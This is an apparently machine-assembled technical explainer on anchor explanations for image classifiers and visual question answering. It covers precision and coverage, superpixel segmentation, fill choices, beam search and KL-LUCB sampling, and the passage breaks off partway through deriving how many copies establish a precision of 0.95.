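# Anchor explanations for image classifiers and visual question answering

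## What an anchor is

An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. The rule names a few features of the input, and while those features stay in place, the model almost always makes the same prediction, even when the rest of the input changes. For an image classifier, which assigns a label such as "beagle" to a photograph, the features are regions of the picture. For a model that answers questions about pictures, they are words in the question. *Nothing Else Matters*, a short workshop paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), proposed such rules. In 2018, the same researchers published the version that current software builds on.

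A superpixel is a connected patch of similar pixels. An explanation method keeps or hides each superpixel as a unit. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues proposed it in *VQA* (2015).

### Explaining one prediction at a time

Suppose a user can send photographs to a classifier and read its labels but has no access to its inner workings, so the classifier is a black box. It labels one photograph "beagle". The label alone does not tell the user whether the classifier would still output "beagle" if the dog's legs were out of view or the background were water. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, treat this kind of question as central to interpretability. In their view, people understand a model to the extent that they can correctly predict its output on inputs they have not yet seen.

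A local explanation takes a single prediction and describes how the model behaves near that input. This behaviour can be simple even when the model as a whole is not. A compact description of the whole model would explain its predictions for every input, but such descriptions hardly exist for images and text because the space of possible inputs is too large for a short set of rules to capture.

LIME, the same researchers' earlier method (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*), first translates the input into units that a person can read, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image. It then makes altered copies by removing some of the units at random, queries the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It limits the number of terms to keep the sum short. In the paper's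 opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation gives positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue. Methods of this family, surveyed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), show the user which features mattered and by how much.

LIME's weights do not show which other inputs they apply to. *Anchors* gives an example from sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable. A neural network classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, which is accurate for this sentence. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too. LIME fitted its weighted sum to a neighbourhood of the first sentence, but the explanation does not show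 where that neighbourhood ends, and users have no obvious measure of distance for working it out. The weights also do not show how well a linear approximation fits the model inside the neighbourhood, where the model may be far from linear.

An anchor replaces the weights with a condition. In the anchor for one sentence, the model predicts positive if "not" and "bad" both occur; in the anchor for the other, the model predicts negative if "not" and "good" both occur. Readers can check a new sentence for both words in an anchor. If either is missing, they know the anchor can't be used to predict the model's output.

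### Rules, altered copies and two measures

A rule A consists of one or more predicates joined by "and". A predicate is a statement about a single feature that is true or false of a given input. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation page for the open-source explanation library Alibi, gives "Relationship = Husband" as an example from census data. For a text, the predicate is "this word is present", and for an image, "this superpixel is visible". A(x) = 1 means that every predicate in A is true of the input x.

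Testing a rule requires altered copies of x, which are drawn from the perturbation distribution, D. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with random others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings to keep the sentences readable. For a row in a table, they substitute values from other rows of the data. D(z|A) is the same distribution restricted to copies z in which rule A holds. With the rule {"not", "bad"}, every word may change except those two.

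Precision is the share of these restricted copies that receive the original prediction:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]$$

The model is f, so f(x) is the prediction being explained and f(z) is the prediction for an altered copy. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 when they differ, and E is the average over copies drawn from D(z|A). A precision of 0.95 means 95 in 100 copies that satisfy the rule keep the label.

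Coverage measures how widely the rule applies. It is the share of all altered copies, this time from the unrestricted recipe, in which the rule happens to be true:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right]$$

The model's output does not enter this formula at all.

To count as an anchor, a rule must be true of x and must reach a minimum precision, the threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Nobody can compute the precision of a rule exactly for an arbitrary black box, since that would mean querying the model on every possible copy. The method therefore estimates it from a sample, and a sample can mislead: a rule whose true precision is 0.93 will still score 96 or better on 100 copies about one time in six. The formal requirement allows for this with a second number, δ:

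$$P\left(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

In words, the sampling must be extensive enough that the rule reaches the threshold with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues use δ = 0.05. Many rules may pass, and among them the method looks for the one that applies most widely:

$$\max_{A\ \text{s.t.}\ P(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau)\ge 1-\delta} \mathrm{cov}(A)$$

The notation differs between the papers and the software. In Alibi, the precision threshold is named "threshold", while "tau" is a tolerance used in the search for good rules.

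### A worked example

A hypothetical classifier shows how the measures behave. It labels a photograph "dog", and the photograph has three patches, which show the dog's muzzle, its ears, and some grass. The recipe D keeps or hides each patch with equal chance, so there are eight equally likely copies.

| Muzzle visible | Ears visible | Grass visible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | dog |
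| yes | yes | no | dog |
| yes | no | yes | dog |
| yes | no | no | other |
| no | yes | yes | other |
| no | yes | no | other |
| no | no | yes | other |
| no | no | no | other |

The rule "muzzle visible" is true in four of the eight copies, so its coverage is 0.5. Three of those four are labeled "dog", so its precision is 0.75. The rule "muzzle and ears visible" is true in only two copies, so its coverage is 0.25, but both are labeled "dog", so its precision is 1. With τ at 0.95, only the longer rule qualifies. If the user had set τ to 0.7, both would qualify, and the shorter rule would score higher on the objective because it covers twice as many copies.

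The most specific rule fixes all three patches and matches only the original photograph, so its precision must be 1. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such a rule is always a valid anchor but of little use. The empty rule has no predicates and covers every copy, and its precision here is 3/8. It can still be the right answer when a model gives the same label after almost any alteration, because it then passes the threshold with a coverage of 1. Seldon describes this model behavior as typical of very imbalanced datasets.

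In the table, "muzzle and grass visible" has the same precision and coverage as "muzzle and ears visible". One prediction can have several anchors, as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit in its definition. The paper calls an anchor perfect when its precision equals 1, so this prediction has at least two perfect anchors. A user who sees only the ears rule could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ears are necessary for the prediction.

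### From the shortest rule to the widest

The 2016 workshop paper did not yet maximise coverage. Its system, aLIME (short for anchor LIME), looked for the rule with the fewest conditions among those that were precise enough:

$$\min_{c \subseteq C_x} |c| \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \mathrm{Precision}(f,x,c,D) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

In this notation, c is the rule, |c| is the number of its conditions, and C<sub>x</sub> is the set of all conditions that are true of x. The quantity 1 − ε corresponds to τ in the later paper, so setting ε to 0.05 again gives a threshold of 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues favoured short rules because they are easier to read and naturally cover more than longer ones.

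Shorter rules usually have higher coverage, because adding a predicate can never make a rule apply to more copies. But rules of equal length can differ in coverage. Suppose the recipe in the dog example keeps the grass in three out of four copies instead of one in two. "Muzzle and grass visible" then has a coverage of 0.375, against 0.25 for "muzzle and ears visible", while both keep a precision of 1. The two rules tie under the 2016 objective, but the 2018 objective selects "muzzle and grass visible" because its coverage is higher.

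*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), the first theoretical analysis of anchors for text, found that in practice the default implementation still uses the older criterion of minimising length, because coverage takes a lot of computation and often no collection of documents is available to compute it on. Where the paper does report coverage, it counts real documents rather than altered copies. Its example anchor for a favourable restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, so 12 per cent of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

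Any coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with the population it refers to. In a textbook chapter on the method, Goerke and Lang use a hypothetical model of survival on the Titanic, where the rule "female and first class" predicts survival with 97 per cent precision and 15 per cent coverage. The 15 per cent refers to the altered copies, and they stress that coverage has no meaning outside the distribution that produced them. This is more restrictive for images, because D generates variants of one photograph and, as they also observe, there is no obvious way to match the superpixels of one image with those of another. A coverage of 0.25 for a dog's muzzle and ears does not measure how many other photographs of dogs the rule would fit.

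### What the guarantee promises

Ribeiro and colleagues say anchors have a guarantee of high precision, but this guarantee is probabilistic in two ways. With τ at 0.95, up to one in twenty of the copies that satisfy the rule may receive a different label. With δ at 0.05, there is also up to a one in twenty chance that the sampling was misleading and the rule's precision is below 0.95.

Both layers hold only for copies that D generates. In the dog example, keeping the grass more often raises the precision of "muzzle visible" from 0.75 to 0.875 without any change to the model, because the one copy on which the rule fails becomes rarer. How far a result under D applies to real images depends on what the recipe puts in place of the hidden regions.

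Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give an example of an exception in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained a small model to sort animals into classes and asked for an anchor for its prediction that a pit viper is a reptile. The anchor had four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. They then used a logic solver to search all possible combinations of feature values for such counterexamples, with larger models and five tabular datasets. The solver found at least one counterexample for 99.7 per cent of the anchors on German credit data, 99.4 per cent on one dataset about reoffending, 84.4 per cent on another (COMPAS) and 80.5 per cent on census data, but for only 3 per cent on data about loans.

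These figures show how rarely an anchor amounts to a logical guarantee. They do not show that the anchors were less precise than promised, because a rule with a precision of 0.99 would still fail the solver's test. A single exception is enough to fail it, even in a combination of values that no real person has. Ignatiev and colleagues can supply rules without exceptions, but their method needs the model written out as a formula, so it does not work on a black box. Their rules are also longer, averaging 9 conditions on the credit data, compared with 2.2 for the anchors.

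*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) places anchors between explanations with a rigorous probabilistic basis and methods that work on any model. It describes them as combining elements of both "but only heuristically", partly because the search for the best rule isn't guaranteed to get close to it.

A correct anchor may reveal little about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it narrows down, in a precise mathematical sense, the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They prove that anchors are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unrestricted depth, even when the user knows the anchor's precision exactly. This is because a rule describes the model only where the rule applies, and a sufficiently complicated model can do anything elsewhere. The proofs concern tabular data, but the reason is general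 enough to matter for images too.

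## Building an anchor for an image

The dog photograph in the worked example came with three patches and a table of labels. For a real photograph, the software has to divide the image into patches, choose what to put in place of the ones it hides, and query the classifier to get the labels.

### From a photograph to altered copies

The software first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the photograph into n superpixels. Every altered copy uses this same division. A string of n bits describes each copy, with a 1 for each superpixel the copy keeps and a 0 for each one it hides. With 15 superpixels, there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible strings.

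An anchor for an image is a set of superpixels. To test a candidate anchor, the software fixes the bits for its superpixels at 1 and draws the remaining bits at random. For example, if the photograph has six superpixels and the candidate consists of numbers 2 and 5, one draw might produce the string 010011. The software then makes a copy of the photograph that keeps superpixels 2, 5 and 6 and covers 1, 3 and 4 with other content, and sends it to the classifier. The copy counts as a success if its top label is the same as the original photograph's. The candidate's precision is estimated as the share of successes over many draws. A search procedure decides which candidates to test and how many copies each one needs.

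Only the top label matters in this comparison. If the classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 for the original photograph and only 0.3 for a copy, the copy still counts as a success as long as no other label scores higher.

In Alibi, the user sets the probability p of hiding each superpixel outside the anchor. The default is 0.5, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image*, the reference page for the image explainer. If the draws are independent, an anchor of k superpixels has a coverage of

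$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = (1-p)^k$$

which is 0.125 for three superpixels at the default setting. The size and content of the superpixels do not enter the formula. An anchor made of one large patch of sky has the same coverage as an anchor made of one ear, and the anchor with the highest coverage is simply the one with the fewest superpixels. With this recipe, the 2016 objective (the shortest rule) and the 2018 objective (the widest rule) therefore agree.

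The value of p also affects what a high precision means. With 15 superpixels and an anchor of three, a copy made at the default setting shows the anchor plus, on average, six of the other twelve superpixels. Only about one copy in 4,096 shows the anchor alone. A precision of 0.95 therefore means that the classifier usually gives the same label when about half the other regions are hidden at random, but it might give a different label for the anchor alone.

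### Three segmentation algorithms

Alibi's built-in segmentation algorithms are quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb. None of them uses the classifier, so a photograph has the same superpixels whichever model the user wants to explain.

Ribeiro and colleagues used quickshift in the 2018 paper. It treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, sets out how it works. The algorithm first computes a density for each pixel (i, j), which is high when many nearby pixels have a similar colour:

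$$P_{i,j}=\sum_{(u,v)\in C_{i,j}}\exp\left(-\frac{(i-u)^2+(j-v)^2+\lVert \xi_{i,j}-\xi_{u,v}\rVert^2}{2k_s^2}\right)$$

Here ξ is a pixel's colour, and C<sub>i,j</sub> is a square window around the pixel. The kernel size k<sub>s</sub> controls how quickly the influence of other pixels fades with distance. The algorithm then links each pixel to the closest pixel in the window that has a higher density, so each chain of links ends at a local density peak. It discards every link longer than a maximum distance d<sub>m</sub>. Each group of pixels that remain connected forms a superpixel with one peak.

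Users of quickshift cannot set the number of superpixels directly, and the effects of its settings are hard to predict. In a flat area, such as a clear sky, tiny random variations in colour decide where the peaks fall. For a slightly simplified version of the algorithm, Garreau proves that the expected number of peaks in such an area is about its size in pixels divided by πd<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup>, provided d<sub>m</sub> is no more than three times k<sub>s</sub>. The usual defaults (k<sub>s</sub> = 5 and d<sub>m</sub> = 10) meet that condition and give roughly one superpixel for every 314 pixels. In his example photograph, they split one nearly uniform area into 56 superpixels, and an anchor search would have to consider all of them even though they differ very little.

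Garreau derives from this result the rule of thumb that multiplying both settings by κ divides the number of superpixels by about κ<sup>2</sup>. He tested it on nearly 1,800 images from three collections. With no maximum distance, doubling the kernel size reduced the count by a factor of 3.7 to 3.8 on average, close to the predicted 4. But doubling both settings from their defaults reduced it by a factor of 8 on street scenes and 14 to 16 on the other two collections. The rule is therefore reliable only when the maximum distance is large.

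Quickshift is better at finding sharp edges. Garreau also shows that when two flat areas differ in colour by at least 3k<sub>s</sub>, the links near their border very probably point away from it, so a superpixel is unlikely to include parts of both areas. A larger kernel size k<sub>s</sub> produces fewer superpixels, but Garreau's result then applies only to borders with a stronger colour contrast.

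SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) gives the user more control over the number of regions. *SLIC Superpixels* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2010) introduced the algorithm. It starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the closest centre in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. To save time, it compares each pixel only with nearby centres.

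The setting "n_segments" is the number of starting centres. "Compactness" controls the balance between colour and position. A high value produces blocky regions of similar size, while a low value makes them follow colour edges more closely. Alibi uses SLIC with ten segments by default.

Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher published the third algorithm in 2004. It treats the photograph as a network that links neighbouring pixels, weighting each link by the difference in colour. Starting with the smallest differences, it merges two regions if the difference between them is small compared with the differences already inside them. Raising the main setting, "scale", makes merges more likely and so gives larger regions. The regions can be irregular, and their number depends on the contrast in the photograph. According to visualime's *image segmentation*, a guide for users of a LIME library, a badly chosen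 scale can produce "an unintelligible maze".

The three algorithms can divide the same photograph into very different numbers of segments. In *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, a demonstration from the image-processing library scikit-image, quickshift divides a portrait of an astronaut into 695 segments, Felzenszwalb's algorithm into 194, and SLIC into 196, although the code requests 250 from SLIC. These counts depend on the settings, so someone who switches algorithms without adjusting the settings may be searching for anchors among several times as many segments.

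### Two standard fills

After drawing the bits, the software fills the superpixels it hides with other content. In the two papers by Ribeiro and colleagues, this content comes from a second photograph of the same size. The software lays it over the first and cuts holes in it where the anchor's superpixels are, producing a collage with parts of a zebra or a dog set into an unrelated scene. As the papers describe the method, the second photograph covers everything outside the anchor, and the copies differ because the software uses different photographs. This is a harsher test than hiding about half of the other regions. The 2016 paper presents the method as more robust than grey or dark patches, but the collages look nothing like real images, so it is unclear how much they reveal about real ones.

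By default, Alibi fills each hidden superpixel with the mean colour of its pixels. A region of brown fur and green grass, for example, becomes a uniform patch of a colour between the two. Users who prefer the paper's fill can supply their own background pictures, and Alibi then copies the pixels from the same position in one of them.

The effect of the mean-colour fill depends on the segmentation. A superpixel of clear blue sky already has almost the same colour throughout, so "hiding" it barely changes the picture. If the image is split into several hundred small superpixels, a person could still recognise the dog with all of them hidden, whereas with ten large superpixels the same fill removes nearly all the detail. A precision measured with mean colours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the superpixels were.

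### The zebra, the beagle, the cat and the shoe

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a "zebra" prediction by Inception V3, an image classifier from 2015. The anchor consisted of some of the zebra's superpixels. With a random image covering the rest of the picture, the classifier would still predict "zebra" around 95 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the pattern behind the prediction does not require four legs or even a head, and that people recognise zebras very differently. The 95 per cent figure matches the precision threshold in the paper's other experiments, so it probably reflects what the search required rather than a separate measurement.

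The beagle example in the 2018 paper uses the same classifier. The anchor covered several parts of the dog, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed some of the collages that the classifier still labelled "beagle". In these, the dog's parts appear under water, in the sky or attached to a human body, and the legs are missing. The classifier gave each collage a "beagle" probability above 90 per cent, although people might consider legs and a plausible setting essential to a beagle.

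That percentage is the classifier's own probability for a single collage, not precision. The researchers picked these collages because their probability was above 90 per cent, so the pictures show that the classifier can assign "beagle" with high confidence in absurd settings, but not how often it does so.

In *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, an example from Seldon's software documentation, Inception V3 labels a photograph of a cat "tabby" with a probability of 0.82, followed by "tiger cat" at 0.14 and "Egyptian cat" at 0.02. The code requests 15 SLIC regions and uses the mean-colour fill, a hiding probability of 0.5 and a precision threshold of 0.95. It outputs a picture in which only the anchor's superpixels are visible.

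If hiding a region changes the label from "tabby" to "tiger cat", the copy counts as a failure, even though both labels describe a cat. The anchor therefore identifies regions that keep the prediction at "tabby" specifically. A smaller set might be enough to keep the prediction at some kind of cat, but to find it, the user would have to group the cat labels before running the search.

The last example uses much simpler images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. In Alibi's *Anchor explanations for fashion MNIST*, a small neural network sorts them into ten classes with 88 per cent accuracy on the test images. Instead of using superpixels, a custom function divides each picture into 28 rectangles, each four pixels high and seven wide. The anchor for a picture of a shoe lies at the heel, and according to the documentation, "the heel alone" appears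 to be sufficient for the model's prediction.

The hiding probability in this example is 0.8, so the copies show less of the rest of the shoe than they would at Alibi's default. Even so, most copies show the heel and about five other rectangles in random positions. If the anchor consists of one or two rectangles, fewer than one copy in 300 shows only the anchor. The example supports the claim that the heel preserves the label when most of the shoe has lost its detail, which is weaker than the claim that the heel is enough by itself.

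Each of these examples explains one prediction by one network, so they do not show how often image classifiers ignore legs, heads or surroundings. The networks are also old or very small, and a current model might need different regions for the same photographs. Finding one anchor does not rule out that another part of the zebra or the shoe would have been sufficient.

### How segmentation limits the answer

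An anchor cannot be finer than its superpixels. The cat photograph measures 299 by 299 pixels, so each of 15 regions contains about 5,960 pixels on average, equivalent to a square of about 77 by 77 pixels. If the classifier's prediction depends only on the stripes on the cat's forehead, the search can only return the whole region around them. That region may also include an ear and part of the wall behind the cat, and the user can't tell which part mattered.

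Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) show in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* how this can hide a flaw in a classifier. They trained a classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, such as invoices and letters. Many of the scans carry an identification code that reveals the category, and earlier research found that classifiers often rely on these codes. Telnoff and colleagues explained their classifier's predictions with LIME, comparing superpixels with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text.

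With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The code occupies a small part of the page, and SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper, which dilutes its weight. Because the researchers selected the 15 cases using the text box results, the comparison leaves out any documents where SLIC revealed the code's importance and the text boxes did not.

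The study did not test anchors, but the merging happens before either method begins, so an anchor built on the same superpixels could include the code only as part of a larger patch of paper. A user might mistake that patch for a meaningless piece of the margin.

Smaller regions do not always solve the problem. Telnoff and colleagues also ran LIME repeatedly on the same documents and compared the region rankings, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The average correlation was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. Adding a grid to cover the rest of the page lowered the correlation for text boxes to 0.84 with 4 by 4 cells and to 0.62 with 30 by 10. More regions allow more combinations, so the same number of copies gives less information about each. Anchors have the same difficulty because every additional superpixel doubles the number of possible copies.

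For photographs, superpixels based on colour do better. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared SLIC with a plain seven-by-seven grid on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers, using methods that, like LIME, score each region's influence. To test the scores, they covered each photograph step by step, once starting with the least influential pixels and once with the most influential, and measured how much better the prediction held up in the first case. For four of the methods, including LIME, the average difference was between 14.6 and 15.8 percentage points with the grid and between 17.1 and 18.0 with SLIC, so the choice of segmentation mattered more than the choice among these methods. This study did not include anchors either, but it suggests that colour is a useful guide when it tends to change at the edge of an object.

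Even in photographs, the edges of colours do not always match the edges of objects, as with a brown dog on brown leaves. Researchers measure the errors by assigning each superpixel to the object that fills most of it and calculating the share of pixels assigned to the correct object. *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) collects published results for SLIC with 500 superpixels, which range from 0.946 to 0.959. About one pixel in 20 is therefore assigned to the wrong object even at this fine scale. Accuracy generally falls as regions get larger. Alibi's default for SLIC is ten regions, and its cat example requests 15, so some regions probably contain both object and background.

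One remedy is to find the objects first. The same researchers did this a year earlier with SPAM, a method presented in *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025). A large pretrained model, Segment Anything, proposes outlines for the objects in a photograph. SPAM removes the overlaps and then divides each object into superpixels that cannot cross its outline. The number of superpixels in an object depends on its area, so a dog that fills a fifth of the photograph gets three out of 15. SPAM places the borders inside each object using colour, position and features learned by a neural network. If the outlines leave a thin strip of pixels unassigned, SPAM can attach those pixels to any nearby superpixel.

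SPAM's superpixels matched the annotated objects in three standard image datasets more accurately than those of earlier methods, while keeping regular shapes. Alibi accepts custom segmentation functions, so a user could build anchors from SPAM's superpixels. An anchor for "beagle" would then be much less likely to include a region that is half dog and half grass.

SPAM can fail when an object is very small or has little contrast with its surroundings, or when the initial outline is poor. Identification codes on scanned documents could therefore be difficult. SPAM's division of an image also depends on what Segment Anything identifies as an object, but a classifier may rely on something else, such as the line where an animal's legs meet the ground. Walther and colleagues evaluated SPAM on segmentation tasks and did not test whether it improves explanations.

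## Searching for the anchor

After dividing a photograph into superpixels and choosing a fill, the software must select which sets of superpixels to test and how many altered copies to generate for each.

### Why the software does not test every set

Fifteen superpixels form 32,768 subsets, and estimating the precision of one subset takes dozens or hundreds of copies. The simple test worked out below requires at least 59 copies to establish a precision of 0.95. Testing every subset this way would take at least 1.9 million queries, or more than five hours for one photograph if each query takes 10 milliseconds.

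With a mean-colour fill, each string of bits produces exactly one picture, so a user could query all 32,768 pictures once and calculate the exact precision of every subset, as in the three-patch table. At the same speed, this would take five or six minutes. But every additional superpixel doubles the number of pictures, so 30 superpixels would take about four months. This shortcut also fails when the software uses random background photographs, because one string of bits can then produce many different pictures.

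A cleverer exact method is unlikely to remove this growth. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) studies a version of the problem in which an anchor must hold without exception on a fixed set of examples the model has already classified. The task is to decide whether there is an anchor with at most k features that also applies to at least c other examples with the same label. This is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the input size.

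Their proof uses the hitting set problem, which asks for a small group of elements that includes at least one member of every set on a list. For an image, each copy that changes the label contributes one set, made up of the superpixels hidden in that copy. A perfect anchor must include at least one of them, or the rule would apply to a copy with the wrong label. In the three-patch example, one failing copy hides only the muzzle, so the anchor must include the muzzle. Another hides the ears and the grass, so the anchor also needs one of those. This gives the two perfect anchors found earlier, "muzzle and ears" and "muzzle and grass".

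Looking only for short anchors helps when there are few superpixels, since fifteen superpixels form only 575 sets of one, two or three. But the number of sets of size k grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of superpixels, and Ordyniak and colleagues show that a fundamentally better method is unlikely to exist for the general problem. They find efficient algorithms for special cases, such as short anchors in collections where every example with a different label differs from the original in only a few features. Alibi's altered copies don't meet that condition, because by default they hide about half the superpixels.

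### From one rule to a beam of rules

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a greedy search that starts with an empty rule and adds one superpixel per round. In each round, it makes a candidate rule for every superpixel not yet included, estimates the precision of each candidate, and keeps the best. It stops when the rule passes the precision test. With 15 superpixels, the search compares 15 candidates in the first round, 14 in the second, and at most 120 in total.

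Greedy search cannot undo a choice. If it starts with a superpixel that looks good alone but combines badly with the others, that superpixel stays in the rule. The method also ignores coverage and simply returns the first rule that passes. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search for all their examples and experiments. It keeps B rules at a time, where B is the beam width, and each round has four steps:

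1. Extend each of the B rules by one superpixel in every possible way, and remove duplicates.
2. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best valid anchor so far.
3. Keep the B candidates with the highest estimated precision.
4. Test each of them against τ. If a candidate passes and has higher coverage than the best valid anchor so far, it becomes the new best.

The search ends when step 2 leaves no candidates. Discarding them is safe because extending a rule never raises its coverage.

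An invented example shows the difference between the two searches. A classifier labels a photograph "beagle", and the software divides the photograph into 15 superpixels. In each copy, each superpixel outside the rule has a 0.5 probability of being hidden. The threshold τ is 0.95 and B is 2. The table gives the true precision of the relevant rules.

| Visible superpixels | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
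| none required | 0.50 | 1 |
| muzzle | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| ear | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| chest | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| muzzle, ear | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| muzzle, chest | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| ear, chest | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| muzzle, ear, chest | 1.00 | 0.125 |

In the first round there are 15 candidates. The muzzle and the ear have the highest precision, so the search keeps both, although neither reaches 0.95. Each can be paired with any of the 14 others, which gives 27 different pairs because "muzzle and ear" appears twice. Suppose no pair outside the table has a precision above 0.80. The search then keeps "ear and chest" and "muzzle and ear", and only "ear and chest" passes the test. In the third round, these two pairs can be extended to 25 different triples, but every triple has a coverage of 0.125, so the search discards them all and returns "ear and chest" after comparing 42 candidates.

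A greedy search on the same photograph would keep only the muzzle after the first round. Its best pair would be "muzzle and ear", which fails, so it would add the chest and return all three superpixels. That anchor is valid, but it includes the muzzle, which isn't needed for the prediction, and has half the coverage of "ear and chest".

A wider beam makes such mistakes less likely. With B = 10 and 15 superpixels, the second round includes 95 of the 105 possible pairs. The search would still miss an anchor made of two superpixels that both looked useless alone.

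### Choosing the best candidates with few queries

The search has to estimate the true precisions in the table. Giving every candidate the same number of copies would be wasteful, because a few dozen may be enough to rule out a patch of grass, whereas determining whether the muzzle or the ear has the higher precision takes hundreds.

Statisticians call this kind of task a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine, or "arm". Pulling the arm means drawing a copy in which the rule holds and querying the classifier, which gives a reward of 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. The arm's average reward is therefore the rule's precision. The anchor search only needs to identify the best arm, whereas a gambler would also want to win as much as possible during the search. Aziz, Anderton and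 colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, call identifying the best arm in this way pure exploration. In the version that the anchor search uses, the user sets the acceptable risk of error, δ, and the algorithm tries to stay within it using as few pulls as possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It puts a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two rates p and q is

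$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence KL(p, q) is zero when p equals q and grows as an observed rate of p becomes less likely under a true rate of q. If the label stayed the same in a share p̂ of a candidate's n copies, the candidate's upper bound is the largest q for which n·KL(p̂, q) is at most β, and its lower bound is the smallest such q. The safety term β depends on δ, and a larger β gives wider bounds.

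To find the single most precise candidate, KL-LUCB first draws some copies for every candidate and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the candidate with the highest observed precision.
2. Among all the others, take the one with the highest upper bound. This is the rival most likely to turn out better.
3. If the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε, stop and choose the leader.
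4. Otherwise, draw one more copy for each of the two, update their bounds, and return to step 1.

In the beagle example, let β be ln 20, or about 3.0, and ε be 0.1. For simplicity, suppose each candidate starts with 100 copies, later copies come in batches of 100, and the observed precisions equal the true ones.

| Copies for muzzle and for ear | Lower bound, muzzle | Upper bound, ear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
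| 100 each | 0.625 | 0.803 | 0.178 |
| 200 each | 0.660 | 0.775 | 0.115 |
| 300 each | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.087 |

The algorithm stops at 300 copies and chooses the muzzle. After its first 100 copies, the chest has an upper bound of 0.741, which is always below the ear's upper bound, so the chest receives no more copies. The comparison takes 1,900 queries, whereas giving all 15 candidates 300 copies each would have taken 4,500.

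An alternative to concentrating on the two critical candidates is "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally and eliminates them as they fall behind. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two strategies and found strong evidence for the more selective one. When the beam is wider than one, the critical candidates are the weakest of the current top B and the strongest candidate outside them. With B = 2, the algorithm would compare the ear with the chest.

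KL-LUCB guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule A is nearly as precise as the best candidate A*:

$$P\left(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge \mathrm{prec}(A^*)-\epsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

This compares A only with the other candidates in the same round. If the search kept the wrong rules earlier, the best candidate in this round may still be a poor start for an anchor.

In the 2016 system, Ribeiro and colleagues also compared candidates by sampling, but they used Hoeffding bounds on the differences in precision. A Hoeffding bound for a single rate extends √(β/2n) to each side of the observed value, whatever that value is. KL bounds narrow as the rate approaches 0 or 1, because results there vary less. For the muzzle at 300 copies, the two methods differ little. The KL lower bound is 0.675, and the Hoeffding lower bound would be 0.669. Near 0.95, where a rule has to pass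 the precision test, using KL bounds saves most of the queries.

### How many copies establish a precision of 0.95

After choosing the most precise candidate, the search must also establish that its precision reaches τ. The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues draws more copies until either the lower bound on the candidate's precision rises above τ and the candidate passes, or the upper bound falls below τ and it fails.

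A simple version of the test accepts a rule when the observed precision p̂ is above τ and

$$n\cdot \mathrm{KL}(\hat p,\tau)\ge \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

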